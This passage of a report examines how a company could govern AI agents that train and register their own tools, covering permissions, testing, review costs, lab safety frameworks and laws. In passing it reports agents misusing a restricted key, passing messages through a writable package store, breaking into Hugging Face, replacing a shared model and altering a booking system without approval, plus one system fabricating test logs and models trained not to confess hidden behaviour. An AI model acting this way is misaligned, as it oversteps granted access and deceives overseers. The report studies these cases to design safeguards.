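Adapters can combine in a less visible way. Sheshadri and colleagues made their test models by adding together the weights of two adapters, one that gave the model a hidden behaviour and one that taught it not to confess. Models with only the behaviour adapter often admitted what they had learned when asked, so testing that adapter alone would have made the combined model seem easier to audit than it was. If agents at the email company can load several registered adapters into one base model, each combination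 they use is a new model and needs its own tests.

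## What permissions does such a pipeline need?

Tests protect the email company only if the training agent can't skip them, edit them or put a model into use before they have run. The agent's instructions can forbid all this, but an agent can lose track of an instruction during a long job, as one probably did on PostTrainBench when it used a restricted key to generate training data. Permissions don't depend on the agent's memory, because separate software checks each request to open a file or change a registry entry and refuses any that the agent isn't allowed to make.

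Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The rule is awkward to apply here because training a model requires private data, money and the ability to produce software that others will run. Applying it is easier if the company divides the pipeline's access into separate permissions and decides who should hold each one.

### Ten separate powers

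Some of these permissions allow more than their names suggest. An agent that can read customer emails can also train a model that memorises them. If it can call outside models, it can use them to label emails quickly, but each call sends a customer's message to another company. Saving new weights to a scratch folder that no service uses is fairly harmless, but saving them to the file that a running service loads also deploys them.

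The table divides the powers among three roles. The training agent builds the model. The independent checker tests the model and takes no part in training it. The checker can be a person or another agent, and has its own login. The human owner is the manager who is responsible for what the tool does.

| Power | Training agent | Independent checker | Human owner | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | The approved training set | Training set and secret test set | Approves access | The model may memorise whatever the agent reads |
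| Spend computing time | Up to a fixed budget | A separate, smaller budget | Sets both budgets | More attempts cost money and give a bad model more chances to pass by luck |
| Read weights | The base model and its own versions | The same files | Approves access | The agent has to train the model, and the checker has to compare it with its base |
| Call outside models | Only approved ones | Only approved ones | Approves each provider | Calls can carry private data out of the company |
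| Write new weights | Its own scratch folder | No | No | A reviewed file must stay as it was when reviewed |
| Register a tool | Private listing only | No | Can open the listing to a trial group | Other agents should not find an untested tool |
| Promote a version | No | Can block it | Yes | The builder should not approve its own work |
| Give a tool credentials | No | No | Yes | A credential can turn a wrong answer into a harmful action |
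| Change tests or logs | No | Can propose new tests | Approves new tests, cannot edit logs | Both are evidence about the agent's work |
| Withdraw a version | Its own private versions | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Delay usually costs more than a mistaken withdrawal |

A credential is a password or key that lets a program into another system. The email sorter needs none, because it receives an email and returns a folder name.

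Permission to withdraw a tool is the easiest to share, but withdrawals can still do harm. Withdrawing the sorter leaves 200 agents without it (an illustrative number, like all the company's figures), and an attacker who can withdraw a repaired version may bring a faulty one back into use. The company should therefore log withdrawals and alert the owner, without making the checker wait for approval.

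Commercial software already gives agents several of these powers. Tuning Engines, a service for fine-tuning and running models, offers an MCP server with more than 60 tools that let an AI assistant start training jobs, run evaluations, review approvals and edit registry entries. The server doesn't let the assistant create the keys that programs use to call models, which would be a dangerous power. But the service's command-line program can both start a training job and approve a pending request. A company that gives an agent a command line needs to check that the agent's key doesn't work for both.

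### When two permissions add up to a third

Suppose the company lets an agent train models to find out whether a small model could sort customers' emails more cheaply. It also lets the agent deploy software, because the agent often repairs the wrapper code. The manager who approved the training considered cost and customer data. The engineer who approved the deployments was thinking of ordinary code, which a colleague could read. Together, the two permissions let the agent replace the model that sorts customers' emails, although nobody decided to allow that.

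In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent with training tools and a deployment path replaced a model it shared with an application. Software that checks one action at a time would have allowed every step. Irregular notes that people usually give agents a goal without specifying the method, so a request to fix a system leaves it unclear whether the agent may change the system's model.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents inside AI companies and treats loss of control as a problem of the whole organisation. It defines loss of control as being unable to reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a company could lose control even with a well-behaved agent, if the agent can replace a model faster than anyone can notice and restore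 the old one.

One remedy is to give training, approval and deployment to different identities, much as companies don't let the clerk who enters an invoice approve its payment. The registry then blocks promotion requests from the identity that trained the model. This only works if the agent can't create a helper agent with the missing permission. The approval should also include the hash of the exact bundle the checker tested, so that nobody can swap the weights afterwards.

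Each job also needs a stated scope that covers changes to models. For a repair to the sorter, it might look like this:

```yaml
task: stop the sorter misfiling refund requests
may_change: [wrapper code, adapter for sort_customer_email]
may_not_change: [base model, other adapters, tests, logs]
training_data: filed_emails_october (read only)
budget: 20 chip-hours, 3 final submissions
result: private listing only
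owner: head of customer support
expires: after 7 days
```

The agent reads this file, but other software has to enforce it, for example by mounting the base model as read-only. If the agent concludes that only a new base model would help, it has to stop and ask. This causes some delay when the agent is right, but the change would affect every other service that uses the base model.

The third remedy concerns the finished tool, which should get no more access than its caller. Suppose somebody gives the sorter a key to the order database so that it can look up whether a parcel has arrived. An agent with no right to see orders could then learn about them by calling the sorter. Engineers call such a tool a confused deputy, because a caller with little access gets it to use its greater access on the caller's behalf. To prevent this, the access during a call should be

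caller's access ∩ tool's access

where ∩ means whatever appears in both. If the caller may read emails and the tool may read emails and orders, the call may only read emails. When one tool calls another, the software adds another ∩, so access can shrink along the chain but never grow.

For a trained model, the rule has to cover the training data too. Anyone who can call a model that drafts replies may be able to extract customers' addresses from it without access to the database. The safe choice is to let only agents with access to the training emails call the model. More agents can call the sorter because its output, a folder name, reveals very little.

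### What MCP, NIST and OWASP offer

The Model Context Protocol controls access with tokens, which are strings a program presents to prove what it may do. A token carries scopes, or named permissions such as `files:read`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a program should start with only the scopes it needs at first and request more as it needs them.

Suppose the company's registry uses three scopes, here called `registry:read`, `registry:add_private` and `registry:promote`. The training agent starts with `registry:read`. When it tries to add the new sorter, the registry returns error 403 with the name of the missing scope. The agent's software then requests a token with `registry:add_private` from an authorization server, a separate service that issues tokens. The authorization server can refer the request to a person or apply a rule. If the rule grants every request,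 the procedure records what the agent requested but doesn't protect the registry.

An agent can also accumulate permissions during a long job. When a program requests a new token, the specification recommends that it request its old scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that trains a model in the morning and does approved registry maintenance in the afternoon could end the day with one token that permits both. Short-lived tokens help, but the authorization server also needs a list of scopes that must never appear on the same token.

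Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and forbids it to pass a caller's token on to another system. To call another service, the sorter must get a separate token. This stops a stolen token from working everywhere, but the second service may then receive only the sorter's identity, so the sorter's own code has to work out what the original caller is allowed to see. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

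Authorization is optional in MCP. Under the specification, servers that run on the caller's own computer take their credentials from the local environment. These servers have the caller's privileges, so the best-practice guide recommends running them in a sandbox, a restricted space with little access to files or the network.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a project on how companies should identify agents. It calls for access systems that can tell agents from people, and logs that connect each action to an agent and to the person who delegated the work. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, many agents borrow a person's or a system's credentials, so a log may show that an employee promoted a model when an agent did.

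The NIST paper is a draft consisting mostly of questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what actions it will need, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November.

An agent that can train its own replacement is harder to identify. If the company approved `email-agent` with one set of weights, the agent may behave differently under the same name once it runs on another. Including the hash of the agent's model in its identity would solve part of this problem, because its permissions would lapse when the weights changed and somebody would have to grant them again. This would also happen after every harmless update, so the approach makes most sense for powers such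 as promotion.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the main dangers, including abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned tools, and operators who approve harmful actions because an agent's explanation sounds confident. OWASP, an open community that publishes security advice, also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits how much it can do with that access before it has to ask for approval. For example, an agent might have access to a chip for a week but need approval after three failed attempts.

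The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, announced by OWASP in September 2026, defines hooks, points where an agent platform lets other software apply a safety policy while the agent runs (OWASP, 2026). Hooks could help control combinations of permissions, because a policy can depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, it could block a deployment by an agent that has just trained a model. Hooks only cover actions that pass through the platform, though. If the agent starts a script that runs elsewhere and later copies the weights, the file server needs its own check.

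Government advice is more cautious. In May 2026, the security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In its summary, the Directorate recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of actions that are hard to reverse, and human review of any request to delete logs before it is carried out. A pipeline that promotes models without human approval would be hard to reconcile with this advice, unless the company can show that promotions are easy to undo.

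### A registration, step by step

The owner has signed the scope above, and an agent is about to train a better sorter. A cautious company could handle the rest in eight steps.

1. Software starts an isolated container with a copy of the base model and the approved emails. The container has no internet access and no passwords for other systems. It can download software packages from an internal store but can't write to the store, because OpenAI's test agents used a writable one to exchange messages.

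2. The software that allocates chips enforces the budget. Twenty hours cost up to $60 at the prices in PostTrainBench. The agent may run as many practice tests on its own data as the time allows, but it gets only three final submissions. At a 5% chance of a lucky pass each time, that gives bad sorters a 14% chance of getting one through, compared with 64% for 20 submissions.

3. Staff label the test emails and set a pass mark for each folder before training starts. The checker records the hashes of the test set and the scoring program and runs both on a machine that the agent can't reach. There is a good reason for this precaution. According to TianPan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine fabricated logs to make it look as if its tests had succeeded. It also removed markers that were meant to detect such inventions.

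4. The agent registers the sorter in a private listing, under a new version number, so the old entry stays in place. Only the checker can see it. The listing includes the test results for each folder and the sorter's lineage, and the checker reads the description because other agents will act on it.

5. The new sorter runs beside the old one for five days. It sorts all 5,000 emails a day, but the company continues to act on the old sorter's answers. If the two disagree on 3% of the 25,000 emails, staff have 750 to look at, which takes about two hours at ten seconds each. They also read a random sample of emails on which both sorters agree, since both may be wrong. After that, ten of the 200 agents start to use the new version.

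6. The owner promotes the version. The approval names the hash of the tested bundle, and the registry changes the default for the other 190 agents.

7. The approval expires after 90 days. Two weeks earlier, the checker tests the sorter on recent emails. If it fails, or nobody runs the test, callers go back to the large general model. An expiry date that simply removed the tool would put people under pressure to extend it without looking.

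8. The company keeps the previous version, its wrapper and the exact base model, and practises switching back. A rollback then takes one change to the registry.

The trial with ten agents is more useful for limiting damage than for gathering evidence about the new sorter. At one call per agent per day, they make 50 calls in five days, compared with 1,000 for all 200 agents. A sorter that is wrong 3% of the time would make one or two mistakes instead of 30. But a fault that affects 1% of emails has only about a 39% chance of appearing in those 50 calls, so most of the evidence has to come from the days when both sorters ran on every email and the company didn't act on the new one's answers.

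GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* describes similar advice from Australia, to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. The company could apply the same principle to each type of tool. After twenty email classifiers have gone through the full procedure without trouble, it might shorten the trial for the next one, but those results would give it no reason to shorten the trial for a model that writes replies.

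### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back restores the old sorter for new emails, but it doesn't undo replies or refunds that agents have already sent, or recover any customer address the tool has leaked.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report of an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant, asked only to book a gym class, changed the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes early. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

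A model's answers are hardest to withdraw once they have become training data. The company can find the models trained on them if each label is stored with the model version that produced it and each model's lineage lists the labels it was trained on. It then has to retrain those models and any model trained on their answers.

It would take less effort to treat training on a tool's answers as an eleventh power and delay it. Suppose the company lets agents use the sorter's answers immediately but forbids training on them for 30 days. At 200 calls a day, about 6,000 answers are waiting at any time, and if someone finds a fault within the month, the company can delete them before any model is trained on them. New models would always be a month behind, though, which hurts most when customers have just started writing about a new product. Labels from staff wouldn't need the delay.

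Restoring the old version can also cause problems, because its faults return with it and tools built since it was replaced may depend on a folder or format that only the new version had. The practice rollback in the last step should therefore include the tools that use the sorter's output.

### What restrictions cost in finished work

Permissions can stop attacks that a language model fails to recognise, but they also make some legitimate tasks impossible. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents CaMeL, a system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each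 piece of data came from and checks a policy before each call.

AgentDojo is a benchmark with tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent solved 84%. That loss is modest for a company whose agents read messages from strangers all day.

Security restrictions could affect a training pipeline's performance quite differently from how they affect performance on AgentDojo, because AgentDojo's tasks are short, while a training agent may work for ten hours and write new programs as it goes. The agents in PostTrainBench found much of their data online, so blocking internet access would have hurt their performance badly. It would hardly affect the email sorter, whose training data is already in the company's files. CaMeL's controls on an agent's calls also wouldn't keep an attacker's refund requests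 out of the training set, because reading those emails is part of the job.

Some limits may help agents do better work. Agents usually trained better models when Yu and colleagues gave them fixed procedures and a single training program. Those were working instructions more than permissions, but the result suggests that a company can remove choices an agent tends to get wrong without losing much.

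### Approving 40 tools a week

Human approval is the most expensive part of the procedure. Suppose the company's agents register 40 tools a week and a full review takes 30 minutes. That is 20 hours, or half of one person's working week. If only a fifth of the tools need a full review and the rest get a three-minute look, the reviewer spends

8 × 30 + 32 × 3 = 336 minutes

or 5.6 hours. The saving doesn't last if the agents speed up. At 400 registrations a week, the same division takes 56 hours, more than one person can work.

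Critics doubt that the hours spent on review would make the pipeline much safer. A reviewer who has approved 39 sound tools is likely to approve the fortieth from habit, particularly if an agent has written a persuasive summary. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion piece from an association of security professionals, calls human review of fast agents a fallacy and the reviewer a weakness in the system. That is too sweeping for this pipeline, since a person can read 40 registrations a week, but the worry about habit still applies. MCP's best-practice guide mentions a related problem, in which overly broad requests for access come to seem normal.

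Strict limits can also remove the reason to use agents. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 30-minute review costs as much as ten hours on the chip. If the reviewer clears the queue once a week, a tool that took an afternoon to train waits three or four days on average. Staff in a hurry may run the model outside the registry, where nobody checks it.

Grading tools by risk addresses much of this, because reviewers can focus on the tools that could do the most harm. A tool would get a full review if it writes text that other agents read, holds credentials, can spend money or changes a model that other services use. A classifier with a few labels, no credentials and ten callers would get a short review. Software should set the grade from the tool's permissions and call log, because an agent that describes its own tool has a reason to make it sound harmless.

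The weakness is that the grade has to predict which tools are faulty. Suppose 20 of the company's 2,080 registrations in a year have a serious fault. To illustrate with guessed rates, a careful full review catches 80% of faulty tools, a full review by a tired reviewer catches 40%, and a three-minute look catches 10%.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Faulty tools caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every tool, always careful | 20 | 16 |
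| Full review of every tool, by a tired reviewer | 20 | 8 |
| Graded review, 15 of the 20 graded high-risk | 5.6 | 12 or 13 |
| Graded review, faults unrelated to grade | 5.6 | About 5 |

Grading works much better than relying on the tired reviewer if it sends most of the faulty tools to full review, but worse if the faults are spread evenly across the grades. The email sorter with the broken complaints folder would probably have received a low grade because it only returns a label. The software also has to recalculate a tool's grade whenever a new tool starts using that tool's output.

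The company could give two randomly chosen low-risk tools a full review each week, which would add 54 minutes. This would reveal large errors in the grading system but not small ones. If 104 such reviews over a year found no faults, the company could conclude only that fewer than about 3% of low-risk tools have faults its reviewer can find. With 1,664 low-risk registrations a year, nearly 50 tools could still have such faults.

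Approval by habit is easier to measure. Once a week, the checker can slip a tool with a known fault into the queue, in a form the registry will never publish, and record whether the reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer approves half of these tools, more approvals won't help, and the company should register fewer tools or give them less access.

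## How should capability growth through self-built tools be governed?

Suppose the email company tests one of its agents in January, when the agent can call 12 tools, and finds nothing dangerous. By December the registry holds several hundred tools that the company's agents built themselves (all the company's numbers are illustrative). The agent still runs on the same weights, but it can do things that the January test did not cover.

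Most rules and company frameworks assess a model when its developer finishes or releases it, so they don't cover capability that an agent gains later by training its own tools. Rules based on a model's size don't cover the tools either, because each one takes far less computing power to train than the models lawmakers had in mind. The new capability depends on the agent together with its tool library, permissions and computing budget, all of which can grow after the assessment.

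Repeating the full assessment for every new tool isn't realistic at 40 registrations a week. A workable rule has to specify which changes matter and who is responsible for acting on them.

### Three company frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models publish policies on when AI becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The policies are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The table compares how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deal with AI that speeds up AI research. Google's thresholds come from its September 2025 version.

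| Company | Threshold for AI research | Internal use | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason | Risk reports include any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much higher risks |
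| OpenAI | High: every researcher in effect gains a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Covers significant agents that only staff use | A substantial advance in an agent, or a significant change in how a model is deployed |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up well beyond historical rates, or AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Covers large-scale internal use for these thresholds | In some areas, reaching a "tracked" level that comes before the critical one |

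By doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers triple the computing power they use for training in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

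Because this condition measures the pace of progress, self-built tools count towards it whenever they speed up research, even if nobody trains a new flagship model. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is right at the threshold, although METR's baseline may differ from the policy's.

The duty to publish an analysis within 30 days is narrower. It applies when Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. The wording doesn't make clear whether the duty applies if an old model becomes more dangerous because its library has grown. The next scheduled report should cover the change, but that could be six months away. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they will grow by a factor of about 3.2 (2^(6/3.6)) in that time.

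Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also getting harder. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI's framework deals with tools more directly. It requires tests to use the best available software around the model and treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. "Significant new features" can require a new assessment. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is defined partly in terms of a model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says Astra reaches that level "with the right tools and access".

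However, under a footnote to the framework, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for an email sorter but riskier for a specialist model, since Noeri's fine-tuned DeepSeek model scored more than twice as high as Opus 5.5 on legal work. Someone has to measure a gain like this before there is reason to believe it has occurred.

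OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can also take a long time to confirm. One of its two indicators is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm this, it would already have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The other indicator, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning. If either indicator is met, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower High level, the framework requires only security controls for self-improvement, whereas for cyber capability it also requires safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

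Google's tracked levels are meant to provide more warning. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk, before it reaches a critical level. In a 2025 announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Google had already extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models at its critical levels for AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating parts of the work. That differs from METR's finding at Anthropic, perhaps because the companies use AI differently or measure acceleration differently.

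### What happened when OpenAI's framework met a real incident

A written duty to protect internal systems helps only if the company carries it out. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards its framework requires for large-scale internal use. Those safeguards should have been in place because OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity.

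OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made afterwards. OpenAI had monitored internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, but not all training runs and other model uses that involved tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools.

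OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

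This monitoring suits a growing tool library much better than a test at release, because it covers an agent whenever it uses tools, including new ones. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The email company could probably afford that, but it has no team to respond to alerts overnight. The monitoring also looks for harmful conduct, so it can miss an agent that becomes much more capable without doing anything suspicious.

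OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would move the assessment much closer to the point where capability grows, but it would still not apply to an agent that improves by writing code tools, because nobody is training the agent's model.

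### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. It does commit to delaying development when it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

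OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

These conditions weaken the frameworks when they matter most, in a close race between companies whose agents are improving their own tools. Both companies now want common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

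Perplexity depends on the model's weights, so an agent gets the same figure with 12 tools as with 500. The other tests would have to measure what the tools add.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out a test for whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model also counts as a provider.

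A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

The email agent trains its sorter for ten hours on one H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it uses 40% of that capacity, the run takes

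10 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of 10²³ is 3.3 × 10²², which is about 2,300 times as much. To reach it, the agent would need 2,300 of these chips for ten hours, or one chip for more than two and a half years. At $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $70,000.

If the company knows how much computing power went into the original model, the limit may be higher still. Training a language model is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token. Qwen says it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so a base model with 8 billion weights would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is about 40,000 times the computing power used in the agent's run.

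If each of the 2,080 new tools the company registers in a year took a ten-hour run, together they would use 3.0 × 10²² operations, still just under the substitute limit. The test also applies to changes made to a particular model, so it wouldn't ordinarily add up separate adapters that agents had trained for different jobs.

The rule is reasonable for its original purpose. A small company shouldn't have to write the documentation for a whole language model just because it taught the model to sort emails. But the computing power used in a fine-tune is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 coding examples to make GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated questions. The Commission expected that, at first, few modifications would reach the limit.

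According to the Act's preamble, a provider's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and that use doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that tidies internal files would probably meet these conditions, but one that decides which customers get refunds might not.

For the largest developers, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to covering a growing tool library. Under the code, giving a model with systemic risk access to additional tools can require its developer to update the model's risk report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. The email company's pipeline is far outside its scope.

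OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the computing thresholds in the law. Its separate Preparedness Framework doesn't use those thresholds, so a small specialist model could still need an assessment under it even if the legal policy doesn't apply.

### American laws, orders and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. This threshold is about seven million times the compute used in the email agent's run. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework.

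SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. The framework it requires must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to California's emergency services office, normally every three months. These rules would apply to a leading AI company whose agents build tools for one another, even if the company never released those tools.

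The rules are less clear about growth after release. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer could therefore decide that a model with the same weights and 500 new tools hasn't been modified.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days California normally allows.

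President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licence in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access lets the government examine a model before release, but it provides no regular way to examine what an agent has built with the model six months later.

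Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. Each would set up evaluations, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so, like other release rules, it would be difficult to apply to capabilities gained later.

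The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, fits self-built tools better. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal agents at work. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, they would be 32 times as long by then.

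### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another way to slow the loop, which is to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

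The delay limits how often a developer can use one model to build the next, though not how large each improvement is. A 90-day delay would allow at most about four new generations a year, and a 60-day delay about six, not counting training time. The delay also gives people time to test each model before it affects the next one, which could make a large difference when gains compound.

How well the waiting period would work for self-built tools depends on what counts as a much stronger model. An agent that keeps its weights and adds a better data cleaner every day hasn't been replaced by a new model, so the waiting period might never begin. Legislators could close this gap by applying the threshold to the agent and its tools together. The developer would then need to measure the combined system regularly to know when it had crossed the threshold.

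David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means companies shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by making it too expensive for new competitors to enter. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But a waiting period would also delay Anthropic's own products, and legislators could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does with its size and revenue limits. Sacks's criticism supports careful exemptions more than it supports having no rule.

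In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their agreement could make a common rule easier to pass, but it also strengthens Sacks's charge, because the largest companies would be helping to write the rule. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human institutions to determine how quickly AI has effects, so they would put more effort into reforming those institutions.

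### When to test an agent again

A rule could require a new assessment after an agent improves by a set amount, such as five points on a fixed set of tasks. This targets capability growth directly, but it requires accurate measurement. If an agent succeeds at about half of 200 tasks, the difference between two such test scores has a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could often trigger an assessment or hide a real gain. With 1,250 tasks, the standard error falls to two points. Using the same tasks each time would reduce the noise further, but agents might start to learn them.

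The company also has to compare each result with the last full assessment. If it compares each month's result only with the previous month's, an agent that gains two points a month never reaches the five-point limit, even though it gains 24 points in a year.

Counting tools is easier, because software can enforce a limit of 50 new tools between assessments without running any test. But at 40 registrations a week, the company would have to reassess its agents about every nine days, mostly because of harmless classifiers. An agent could also avoid the limit by putting ten functions into one tool. And a single tool that finds software vulnerabilities could change what the agents can do more than 50 classifiers combined.

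A better trigger for reassessment would depend on the kind of tool an agent registers. The company could reassess its agents when one of them registers a tool that helps build other tools, can change a model that other services use, or can access a new kind of system, such as payments. It could also reassess them on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, in case many small changes add up. Someone would still have to classify each tool, but that is quicker than testing the agents.

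The original assessment could also measure some of the later growth if the developer gave the agent ten hours, a chip and permission to build any tools before the test. This would cost about $30 in chip time. It would underestimate what 200 agents can build in a year, so later tests would still be necessary.

At $2 a task, running these tests on 1,250 tasks costs $2,500 each time. Google can easily afford that, but it could be a serious expense for a two-person company whose agent only sorts email, so it would make sense to exempt agents that can produce only low-risk tools. People who run open-weight agents privately could ignore the requirement, and no regulator would have a record of the agent's earlier score.

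### Capping compute or layers

A regulator could limit the resources that make capability grow instead of measuring capability itself. A cap on training compute is simple to state, and cloud companies already measure how long customers use their chips. A yearly cap of 10²¹ operations would allow about 70 runs like the email sorter's.

The same 70 runs could produce a dangerous specialist. A compute cap low enough to prevent that would also stop much ordinary fine-tuning. Caps are more useful against a large research loop, which needs thousands of chips, than against a person who fine-tunes one model. They also don't limit improvements from code tools, since writing those tools involves no training.

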